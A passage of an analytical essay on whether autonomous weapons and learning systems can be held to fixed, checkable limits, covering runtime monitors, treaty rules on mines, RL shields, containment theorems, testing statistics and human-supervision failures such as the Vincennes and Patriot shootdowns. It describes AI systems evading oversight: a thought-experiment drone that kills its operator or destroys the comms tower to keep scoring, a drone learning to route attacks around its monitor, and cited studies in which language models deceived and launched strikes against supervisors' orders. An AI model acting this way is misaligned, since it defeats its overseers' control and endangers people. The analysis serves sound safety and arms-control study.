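The other reason would remain even if the monitor could read the operator's mind, because understanding depends partly on what the operator would have believed if the facts had been different. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a target. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The soldier's belief is true, and she has good grounds for it because the feed has been reliable. Yet she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty, so she doesn't know that civilians are there. No record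 of that one event would distinguish her true belief from knowledge. Schneider found the same obstacle with secret information leaking from one part of a program to another, because whether it leaks in a given run depends on what would have happened in other runs.

Testers can get around this before deployment by staging the other runs. They could show trained operators a series of proposed targets and slip in buses, ambulances and faked images. If the series includes 59 wrong targets and the operators veto them all, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one in twenty, at least under those conditions. This makes "understands" a requirement that an operator can fail, though it does not guarantee that a particular operator understands a particular attack.

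Schneider's analysis also implies that a system that does nothing obeys every rule of the form "this never happens", so a weapon that never fires would pass a specification made up entirely of such rules. Armies won't buy that weapon, and they will press for exceptions to any rule that makes a useful weapon resemble it.

An enforceable rule can also fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent, because somebody has to translate it into events that a monitor can detect. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor can detect every way of sending a message. A rule against "attacking" outside a box has the same weakness. The monitor might block a dive on a target but fail to detect a drone that runs out of fuel and crashes with a live warhead, or one that passes the target's location to another drone.

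### What the law requires of mines

International law already has rules for weapons that leave human control, and some of them are precise enough for an inspector to apply. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, on naval mines, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

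The drafters accepted that people would lose control of the mine and limited what could happen next, rather than trying to define good control. Because the rule applies to the mine's construction, an inspector can put one in a tank of water, wait an hour and try to set it off. The wording is less clear about when control ends. A crew that drops a mine and leaves has arguably lost control at once, but a navy could claim that control lasts as long as the ship can still recover the mine. The rule also does not specify how many mines may malfunction.

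States filled that second gap for landmines in 1996, when they amended the CCW's protocol on mines. The rule covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and those that troops lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most one in 100 of those that remain.

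A tester can use these figures to calculate how many mines to test. If 29 mines in a row self-destruct on time, that supports the 10 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 in a row at the same confidence. The same annex requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grammes of iron.

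The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the amended protocol, so rival powers can agree on failure rates for a weapon nobody is watching, although this agreement allowed a state to put off compliance for up to nine years. But a timer is easy to write a rule about because it runs much the same in a laboratory as in a field, apart from the effects of heat and damp, and enemy deception, such as disguising a truck, doesn't affect how long its battery lasts. The rule also limits only how long the mine is dangerous. It doesn't specify whom the mine may kill in its first 30 days or put anyone in charge of it.

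### Evolution and self-made rules

China and France have each tried to define the weapons they consider unacceptable, and both definitions refer to machines that change themselves.

China set out five characteristics of autonomous weapons in a 2018 working paper for the CCW's expert group. Under the first four, the weapon is lethal, nobody intervenes during its whole mission, nobody can terminate it once it has started, and it kills regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is "evolution", meaning the weapon can learn autonomously by interacting with its environment and expand its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". In 2022 China used much the same list to describe the autonomous weapons it would prohibit.

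Read naturally, the definition covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so a manufacturer could escape it by fitting an off switch. The wording on evolution also doesn't specify whose expectations count or where they are recorded. If a designer expects a weapon to learn almost anything, almost nothing it learns will exceed those expectations. A rule could make this testable by requiring the manufacturer, before the weapon enters service, to file a description of what it may do, and by counting anything outside that description as a breach.

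In a 2021 opinion, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly those for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use. Such a weapon can also decide on actions without the military command assessing the situation. France rejects such weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones that stay within a framework their commanders have set.

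The French wording is easier to test. If the rules are in a file, an inspector can check whether the weapon's software can write to that file. However, a drone could keep the rule "attack only tanks" word for word while online learning changes what it recognises as a tank, and therefore which vehicles are in danger. On a narrow reading, the French definition does not cover this change. China's would do so only if nobody had expected the change.

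Both definitions also describe weapons so extreme that few armies would want them. A ban on any change to the model's parameters after arming covers more cases and doesn't depend on what anyone expected. It also forbids harmless improvements, but that seems acceptable because an inspector can check compliance by comparing two numbers.

### A specification for one munition

For example, a loitering munition that searches for self-propelled howitzers (large guns on tracked vehicles) might have a specification with seven clauses. "Attack" here means the start of the final dive.

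| Clause | What checks it | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on a point outside a loaded box, two kilometres on each side | Position sensor and stored map | False satellite signals shift the measured position |
| No attack more than 20 minutes after arming | Clock | The clock fails |
| No second attack | Counter | The one attack hits the wrong thing |
| No attack on anything except a self-propelled howitzer | Trained model | The model mistakes another vehicle for a howitzer |
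| No attack until the operator has had 10 seconds to veto it, and none after a veto | Clock and signed messages from the console | The operator misjudges the image or isn't looking |
| No attack once the radio link has been silent for 3 seconds, and an abort if a dive has begun | Clock and radio | The dive has gone too far to abort |
| No change to the model's parameters after arming | Comparison of digital fingerprints | Something outside the fingerprint changes |

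Simple instruments can check six of these clauses, and an inspector can try to make the munition violate each of them on a test range. The inspector might present the munition with a false target just outside the box, or cut the link five seconds into the veto window, and the munition fails if it dives.

Even the simple clauses need careful wording. If a dive takes 15 seconds, a munition that starts its dive at 19 minutes and 55 seconds will explode after the 20-minute limit. The specification can permit this, or it can require the last dive to start by 19 minutes and 45 seconds. It should also require a switch that disconnects the explosive at the end of the mission, because a munition that runs out of power could otherwise fall on a village with a live warhead.

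How much time the veto clause gives the operator depends on when the munition starts counting. Suppose that an image takes two seconds to reach the operator and a veto takes two seconds to come back. If the munition counts ten seconds from the moment it sends the image, the operator has six. If it starts counting when the console's acknowledgement arrives, the operator gets the full ten. Timing the veto window doesn't show whether ten seconds is enough for a person to judge a target.

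The link clause supports the veto clause. Without it, an enemy could jam the radio during the veto window, and the munition would attack even if the operator objected, because no veto would arrive. The ban on starting an attack without a working link is enforceable because the monitor detects the loss of signal and blocks the dive. The abort cannot work right up to impact, so the specification has to state the last moment at which it must work, and an inspector can test that too.

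The clause on parameters depends on a complete list of what counts as a parameter. Some software also stores running averages of brightness or noise and adjusts to them. If these values affect what the model recognises, the fingerprint should include them, or the specification should limit how much they can change.

The remaining clause concerns howitzers. A monitor can check that the model gave a vehicle a score above 0.98, but it cannot check that the vehicle is a howitzer, because the only evidence on board is the model's output. An inspector can fail the munition on this clause only if the clause includes an error rate. For example, it might require the munition to mark no more than one in 1,000 other vehicles as a howitzer, in scenes that the inspector chooses and the manufacturer has never seen. Testing this would again take about 3,000 scenes without an error, or about 4,750 with one.

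The effect of a one-in-1,000 error rate depends on the traffic. Suppose the munition sees 200 civilian trucks in its 20 minutes and there is no howitzer in the box. If the errors are independent and nobody uses the veto, the chance that it attacks a truck is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent. If the box also contains two howitzers, and the model recognises each with a probability of 90 per cent, it would on average mark 1.8 howitzers and 0.2 trucks, so one mark in ten would be wrong. A buyer who wants no more than one wrong attack in 100 must make that a separate requirement and specify the assumed traffic, which no test of the munition alone can confirm.

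This munition would fail Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, despite all seven clauses. It operates at level 4, which they would accept only for defending occupied sites and vehicles, and it both loiters and uses a trained model. Replacing the veto with an approval would bring it to level 3, which might be acceptable if a person had confirmed that there were no civilians in the box. The change is easy to enforce, since the monitor only has to wait for a signed message. It would also make silence safe, because the munition wouldn't attack if it received no message. The drawback is that it couldn't attack while the operator was busy with another drone.

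The specification guarantees an opportunity to supervise. The operator gets an image, a fixed time and a working button, within limits that apply whether or not anyone is watching. Only trials with operators can show how often they use that opportunity well.

### Signing the limits in advance

Somebody still has to choose the box, the time and the acceptable error rate for each mission, and take responsibility for them. Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders do this in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would similarly authorise a weapon's actions before a period in which people could not intervene because events would move too fast or the weapon would be out of contact.

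The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down fast engagements so people could think about each decision, and speed up long patrols so nobody lost concentration. The resulting document would describe the weapon and the conditions it needs, list the missions it may carry out, and record the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also set out legal obligations, safety procedures, lines of responsibility and the records the weapon must keep for later review.

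Such a directive would make the tracing condition easier to check, because a named person would have signed a statement of what the weapon could do and accepted responsibility for it. It would also expose the worst gaps in information. For example, a commander who had to write down how many civilian trucks to expect in the box might find that nobody had counted them.

Devitt's proposal doesn't make a vague limit testable, however. Devitt acknowledges that it is only a method and sets no specific legal or operational limits. "Avoid excessive risk to civilians" would be as hard to check in a signed directive as anywhere else, but the seven clauses could be written into a directive as they are.

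The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks. Patients who sign a directive accept risks to their own bodies, but the people in the box haven't agreed to any risk. A doctor who meets an unforeseen situation can stop and consult the family, while a munition that has lost its link can't consult anyone. These differences are a reason to ban attacks in any situation the directive doesn't cover. A ban is also the only kind of instruction that a simple monitor can reliably enforce.

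## Can fixed limits hold on a system that learns?

A monitor that keeps a drone within set boundaries can still work after engineers retrain the drone's targeting model, because it limits where the drone goes, not how it picks targets. Supporters of fixed limits rely heavily on this argument, which holds for limits on where and when a weapon acts. Their argument is weaker for limits on what a weapon learns, and freezing the model solves less of that problem than it seems to.

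### A frozen model in a changing war

Freezing a model fixes the function $f(x;\theta)$, so the same image always gets the same score. It does not fix the images. Let $P(c)$ be the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon meets in condition $c$, and let $e(c)$ be how often the model mistakes a vehicle in that condition for a target. The overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_c P(c)\,e(c).$$

Freezing holds each $e(c)$ constant, but the war keeps changing $P(c)$.

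Suppose a model mistakes one in 10,000 plain civilian trucks for a missile launcher, but one in 100 trucks that have a metal cage on the roof. During testing, one truck in 100 has a cage, so the overall error rate is about one in 5,000. A year later, drivers near the front have put cages on half their trucks to protect them from drones. This raises the error rate to about one in 200, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

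Engineers call this kind of decline drift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among the problems that rules for older, non-adaptive weapons were not designed to handle, and warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways their operators can't detect. They would apply stricter oversight to any weapon that depends on machine learning with risks such as drift and whose learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a person makes the final decision. These criteria would cover the frozen model in the example, but a definition like China's, which requires a weapon to evolve beyond human expectations, would exclude it.

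In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call for a safeguard relevant to drift, in which every anomaly in a weapon's logic, sensing or behaviour produces a signal that a person can recognise in time to respond. Software can do part of this by comparing incoming images with the training images and raising an alarm when they differ too much. But it can't tell from the images alone whether the difference will cause errors. Fresh snow might change every pixel without causing any, while a cage causes many by changing only a few pixels.

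A frozen model can also behave differently from one minute to the next if the software around it has a memory. A tracking program may store what the drone saw earlier in the flight and feed it back in with each new image. The drone's response to a truck then depends partly on what it saw before, so an enemy could place a decoy early on the route to influence how the drone responds later.

### Limits on actions and limits on learning

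The proof that a monitor can keep a drone behind a border uses the drone's position, speed and braking power. It does not depend on the parameters $\theta$, which learning changes, so learning cannot invalidate it.

Some limits on learning are much easier to enforce than others. "No parameter may change after arming" is easy, because a program only has to compare a digital fingerprint of the current parameters with one taken at arming. "The system may learn anything except to attack ambulances" is very hard, because it covers the model's output for every possible picture of an ambulance, and no entry in the parameter file corresponds to it. Engineers might instead cap how far the parameters can move from their approved values. A simple program could check this, but even a tiny change in the parameters can push a bus's score from just under the firing threshold to just over it, so the cap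 would not limit wrong attacks.

A system that learns can still find a way around a fixed limit on its actions. If training rewards a drone for every target destroyed, and the monitor stops it from diving outside its box, the drone may learn to pass targets outside the box to other drones. People outside the box would then still die even though the monitor worked. A designer therefore has to check which routes to an attack the monitor does not cover, and repeat the check after each round of training.

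### Rice's theorem

Some computer scientists cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to argue that nobody can give a general guarantee about what an intelligent machine will do. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as "never attacks outside its permitted area", rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

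Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, applied this reasoning to machines that might harm people. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an inspector has a program, Harm, that can always tell whether another program will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Build a machine that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then harms people.
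3. This machine harms people only if $T$ eventually finishes. By answering the question about harm, the inspector's program would also reveal whether $T$ finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. The inspector's program therefore cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a program that contains a copy of the inspector's software. The program runs the inspection on itself and then does the opposite of what the inspection predicted.

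*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over a system's full range of inputs. It also notes that this theorem applies only to behaviour. A fingerprint check tests whether a parameter file matches the approved one, so the theorem does not rule it out.

The best reply is that a weapons designer needs only one program and a proof about it, not a procedure that works for every program. A test authority can refuse to approve any program without a proof, including the one that contains the inspector's software. It will reject some safe weapons along with the dangerous ones, but Rice's theorem does not rule out an inspector this cautious. Melo and colleagues make much the same argument. They stress that the results concern an *arbitrary* system, and propose building systems from parts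 and operations that engineers have already proved safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think this doesn't help with a superintelligence, because its input is the state of the whole world. A loitering munition is far less capable than a superintelligence, and its monitor takes only a position, a clock reading and a few radio messages as input.

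The theorem does not strictly apply to the recognition model either. A typical model performs a fixed number of calculations on an image of fixed size, so it always finishes, and in principle an inspector could try every possible image. But Melo and colleagues point out that an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with eight bits for each pixel, has $2^{80{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits, so checking them all is impossible in practice.

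A model that always finishes may run forever when engineers put it in a loop, as they do in a drone that looks, acts and looks again. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and suggested a counter that forces the loop to end. A 20-minute timer does this for a munition, which at 50 decisions a second makes at most 60,000 decisions before it stops. As the paper acknowledges, people can in principle check a system that always stops, but this doesn't make the system safe.

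Their other proposal is a filter that runs a "judge" function on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. The filter works if someone can write the judge, which they admit is the main difficulty. A judge for "inside the box" takes a few lines of code, but one for "this is a howitzer" would itself have to be a recognition model.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a more ambitious plan in which dangerous hardware, including drones, would run only software that carries a mathematical proof of its own safety. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy, and they mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. An AI could therefore write both the software and the proof without anyone having to trust it.

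Under this plan, engineers could retrain a flight controller every night and load the new version only if its proof passed. The plan would help less with target recognition. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proven software will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy, and hope that other AI tools will translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. Even then, the proof would need a formal definition of a howitzer in terms of pixels. Nobody has one, and that is a bigger obstacle to a guarantee than Rice's theorem.

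### Shields that block unsafe actions

Researchers have tested fixed limits on systems that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. It often has to try a bad action to learn that the action is bad. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to make this safer. Engineers can put penalties into the reward, require the program to keep a separate measure of unsafe behavior low, or use a program called a shield to block unsafe actions before they happen.

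A shield is a kind of runtime monitor that engineers compute from a model of the world. They list the states the system must never reach, such as a collision, and treat the world as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. An algorithm then adds every state from which the opponent can force the system into a listed state in one move, whatever the system does. It repeats this step until the list stops growing. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of the listed states.

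*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows why a shield has to look ahead. Its example is a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. Once the inlet is opened or closed, it has to stay that way for at least three time steps. If the inlet closes when the tank is nearly empty, the tank might run dry before the inlet can reopen, so the shield prevents it from closing when the water is that low.

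They tried shields on this tank, on robots in small grid worlds, on a simulated car, and on a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded systems performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The shielded car learned to drive around a block without ever hitting a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. A desktop computer produced the car's shield in two seconds.

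Könighofer and colleagues found much the same with a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone. They designed the shield as if the second drone were trying to ram the first. The shielded drone never had a collision, even in training. The unshielded one also learned to avoid collisions, but only after causing many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* extends the method to systems that see only part of their surroundings, and again exploration was safe only with a shield.

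These results strongly support the claim that a limit on actions can hold while the system it constrains learns. But they all come from simulations in which the shield had a good model of a simple world. In Seaquest, the researchers took the submarine's oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas a drone has to estimate its position from signals that an enemy can fake.

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. In the construction used by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the world does something the model had ruled out, the game counts as already won and the shield no longer has to prevent anything. That convention is reasonable in a proof, but in a weapon it means the guarantee can lapse in a situation nobody foresaw. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

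The worst-case approach also sometimes leaves no safe action. Engineers can then build a shield that allows some risk. In a test with gusts of wind, a simulated drone flew a long way around the buildings when its shield allowed no risk. When the shield allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings and learned faster, but it committed more violations.

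Small permitted risks can add up. In another of their examples, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a safe alternative is always available. A shield that caps the risk at 10 per cent over the next four steps will allow the risky action every time, because the system could choose the safe one at every later step. If the system takes the risk four times in a row, the chance of disaster is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent. A weapon with a limit like this would also need a running total of the risk it had already taken. Some shields also relax their threshold as the learner improves, so their limits are not fixed.

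### The drone that did not kill its operator

The difference between penalising an action and blocking it helps explain a story that spread around the world in 2023. At a conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it not to attack, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send it orders.

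There was no such simulation, so the story is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running any such test.

As a thought experiment, the drone story is a reasonable argument against relying on penalties. Each penalty makes one way of earning points less attractive and leaves the others open. The drone attacks the tower because it is allowed to strike unless it receives an order not to. A monitor that blocked every attack lacking a signed approval would remove the incentive to attack the operator or the tower, since without them the drone would receive no approvals and earn no more points.

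### Learned pilots in a real fighter

The best-known flight tests of learned control in combat used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to try out experimental software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew it 21 times with AI pilots, some of which were trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. The tests ended with mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

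The limits were outside the learned software. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. The AI pilots also had to follow the Air Force's training rules, which set a minimum distance between aircraft. The X-62A's control system is designed to disengage experimental software and return control to the safety pilot if the flight exceeds certain limits.

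DARPA also reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This is good evidence that engineers can keep changing a learned system and still fly it safely, as long as something that doesn't change can take over.

The 21 flights are weak evidence about how often the AI would fail without those protections. Even if none had needed an intervention, they would show only that the failure rate was below about one in eight, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also treats the flights as tests of a single system, but the software kept changing between them. A small attack drone would not have a safety pilot on board.

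### Evidence from frontier models

The most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, are harder to limit because people usually limit them through instructions, and an instruction is just one more input to a language model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that present safety methods cannot guarantee that such models will reliably reduce risk in military use. They add that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

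They rely partly on two sets of simulations by other researchers. In the first, from 2024, five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate the conflict, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. The second, a 2025 study of 12 newer models, found that they could deceive and behave catastrophically without being told to. They could even launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors.

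These were role-playing exercises in text, and a model playing the leader of a nuclear power may produce drama like that in its training text. The results don't measure how often a real planning system would disobey, but they do show that a clear order does not set a fixed limit on what a model does. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

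A military that uses such a model to plan attacks should therefore control what it is connected to. A language model may send a command to fire despite instructions not to, but the command has no effect on a gun whose firing circuit stays open until an officer's signed message closes it. This protection fails if the model can obtain the officer's signing key or send messages through another system, so the designers have to block its access to both.

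### Thirty thousand trials, and then an update

A monitor can enforce limits on place and time with something close to a proof, but for the recognition model a military has to rely on statistics, which require many trials. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails fewer than once in 10,000 uses, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the earlier approximation $p \approx 3/n$. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000, and if two fail, to about 63,000.

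A good weapon can easily miss this standard. One that fails on average once in 20,000 uses, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 285,000 uses.

If each trial is a 20-minute flight, 30,000 trials take 10,000 hours. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would need about four months. Testing the model on recorded images is far quicker, but the images have to be independent of each other. A video camera records 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes, and if they all show the same road in the same light, testers learn very little from them about how the model performs on other roads.

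These figures apply to a single set of parameters. When engineers retrain the model, the old trials tested a weapon that is no longer in service, so the US directive requires appropriate testing after any change. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that no military has the time and money to test systems that engineers continually upgrade.

That goes a little too far, because testers can reuse some of the old evidence. A new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. Testers can run both on 30,000 fresh scenes and examine only the disagreements. If the update changes one classification in 1,000, a person has to check about 30 scenes instead of 30,000. If none of them is a new error, the new model fails fewer than twice in 10,000 uses, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Diplomats could also use this method to define a "material" change,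 by limiting how many classifications an update may alter before it needs a full retest.

The shortcut depends on conditions staying roughly as they were in the original trials, but engineers often retrain a model because conditions have changed. If half the trucks now have cages, the error rate from those trials no longer applies to the old model, let alone the new one.

The war in Ukraine has made this problem urgent. Accounts of the fighting generally describe drone and jammer operators adapting to each other within weeks or months. Many include new radios and airframes as well as software, so they don't show how often anyone retrains a recognition model. If a unit loaded a new model every four weeks, a full set of trials for each version would come to 390,000 trials a year, and the four-month flight programme would finish when the model it tested was already three or four versions old.

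Official reviews are even slower. Annett and Giordano think American policy lags behind the technology, and they propose revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons every two to three years. The White House has since ordered a yearly review. A yearly review can set the procedure for approving updates, but it can't assess the updates themselves.

A state could avoid the problem by banning updates for the length of a war, but this would put it at a military disadvantage. An enemy that finds a paint pattern or decoy that makes the model misidentify targets can use it against every drone in the fleet until the war ends. If the pattern cuts the model's success rate from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, the army needs twice as many drones to destroy the same number of targets. A government is unlikely to accept that while its enemy is free to retrain its own models.

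A ban on updates could also harm civilians. Once engineers discover that the model mistakes caged trucks for launchers, the ban would force the army either to keep using a model with a known, deadly fault or to ground the fleet. Anyone who defends fixed limits by treating every update as a danger overlooks this risk.

A better rule would let engineers update the model between missions but keep the monitor the same, and would set the limits according to test results. Suppose testers have time for only 1,000 fresh scenes before a new model enters service. If the model makes no mistakes, they can claim that it fails less than once in about 330 uses. Making no mistakes on 30,000 scenes would support a claim 30 times stronger.

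The munition in the earlier specification sees 200 civilian trucks in 20 minutes. The chance that it wrongly attacks at least one of them is about 2 per cent at a failure rate of one in 10,000, but about 45 per cent at one in 330. To bring the risk back to 2 per cent, the monitor would have to end the mission after about seven trucks, or roughly 40 seconds. The army could extend the time as testers gathered more evidence. Few commanders would want a munition that searches for only 40 seconds, so they would probably ask an operator to approve each attack until there was enough evidence to allow longer missions.

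## Can people supervise weapons at the speed of combat?

When testers don't have enough evidence about a new model, an army can ask an operator to approve each attack. This protects people only if the operator has the time and information to recognise a wrong target. Accident inquiries, experiments and recent wars all show cases in which someone had the authority to stop a weapon but lacked the time or information to recognise the mistake.

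### How many munitions can one person watch?

Suppose one operator is responsible for 20 loitering munitions, and each requires one 10-second decision every minute. Each minute's decisions would take 200 seconds, but the operator has only 60, which is enough to supervise six munitions at most.

If the weapons need approval to attack, the other 14 keep circling. If the operator can only veto attacks, those 14 attack without anyone having looked at their targets. The operator could also spend three seconds on each of the 20, and the log would record 20 human decisions.

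Even six is too many, because requests don't arrive at neat intervals. Let $s$ be the time per decision and $\rho$ the share of the operator's time that decisions take up. If requests arrive at random and wait their turn, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With three munitions, $\rho$ is one half and the average wait is 5 seconds. The average wait rises to 10 seconds with four munitions and 25 seconds with five, and with six the queue grows without limit.

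Delay matters more with a veto than with an approval, because a veto request expires. If the veto window is also 10 seconds, the operator cannot finish judging in time any request that arrives during another decision. The operator therefore misses a share $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of requests, which is 40 per cent with four munitions and a third with three.

An experiment with US Navy personnel points to a similar limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 people to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Participants' performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to do badly when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which would lower the limit in the example above from six munitions to four.

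All of this depends on each decision taking 10 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds. If operators took only that long, each could supervise twice as many munitions, but the proposal isn't evidence that five seconds is enough to tell a bus from a launcher.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

More time doesn't help if the person deciding has the wrong information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the report of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

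Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. He was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots.

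The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's track but could not show its altitude in real time. Smaller displays at the operators' consoles showed it climbing steadily, but one operator reported that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the display on his own console.

The crew also believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had matched it to a military transponder signal, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground in Iran. Navy medical staff thought that stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain the false reports of a descent. In scenario fulfillment, people who expect an attack may unconsciously fit what they see to that expectation.

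Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. The system's data were right and the people misread them, so the accident is poor evidence that a human check always makes a weapon safer.

Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a joint military and civilian airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

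Another layer of approval would probably not have saved the airliner. Rogers had already asked his superior, who agreed to the attack but told him to warn the aircraft first. The superior had no usable live data link and relied on reports from the Vincennes. A better rule would have required someone to read the altitude from a console before Rogers fired, which takes a few seconds. Crowe recommended that senior air-defence officers confirm important reports this way.

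### Two Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power.

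The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were much too broad, since they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just Iraq's. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

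Stricter supervision would probably have helped here. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The crew needed information from outside the battery more than another chance to decide whether to fire.

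After this accident, commanders tried to add supervision. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

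Accounts of this accident differ on who was at fault. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the investigators' public summary did not explain how. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both claims could be true if the training differed from the written procedures.

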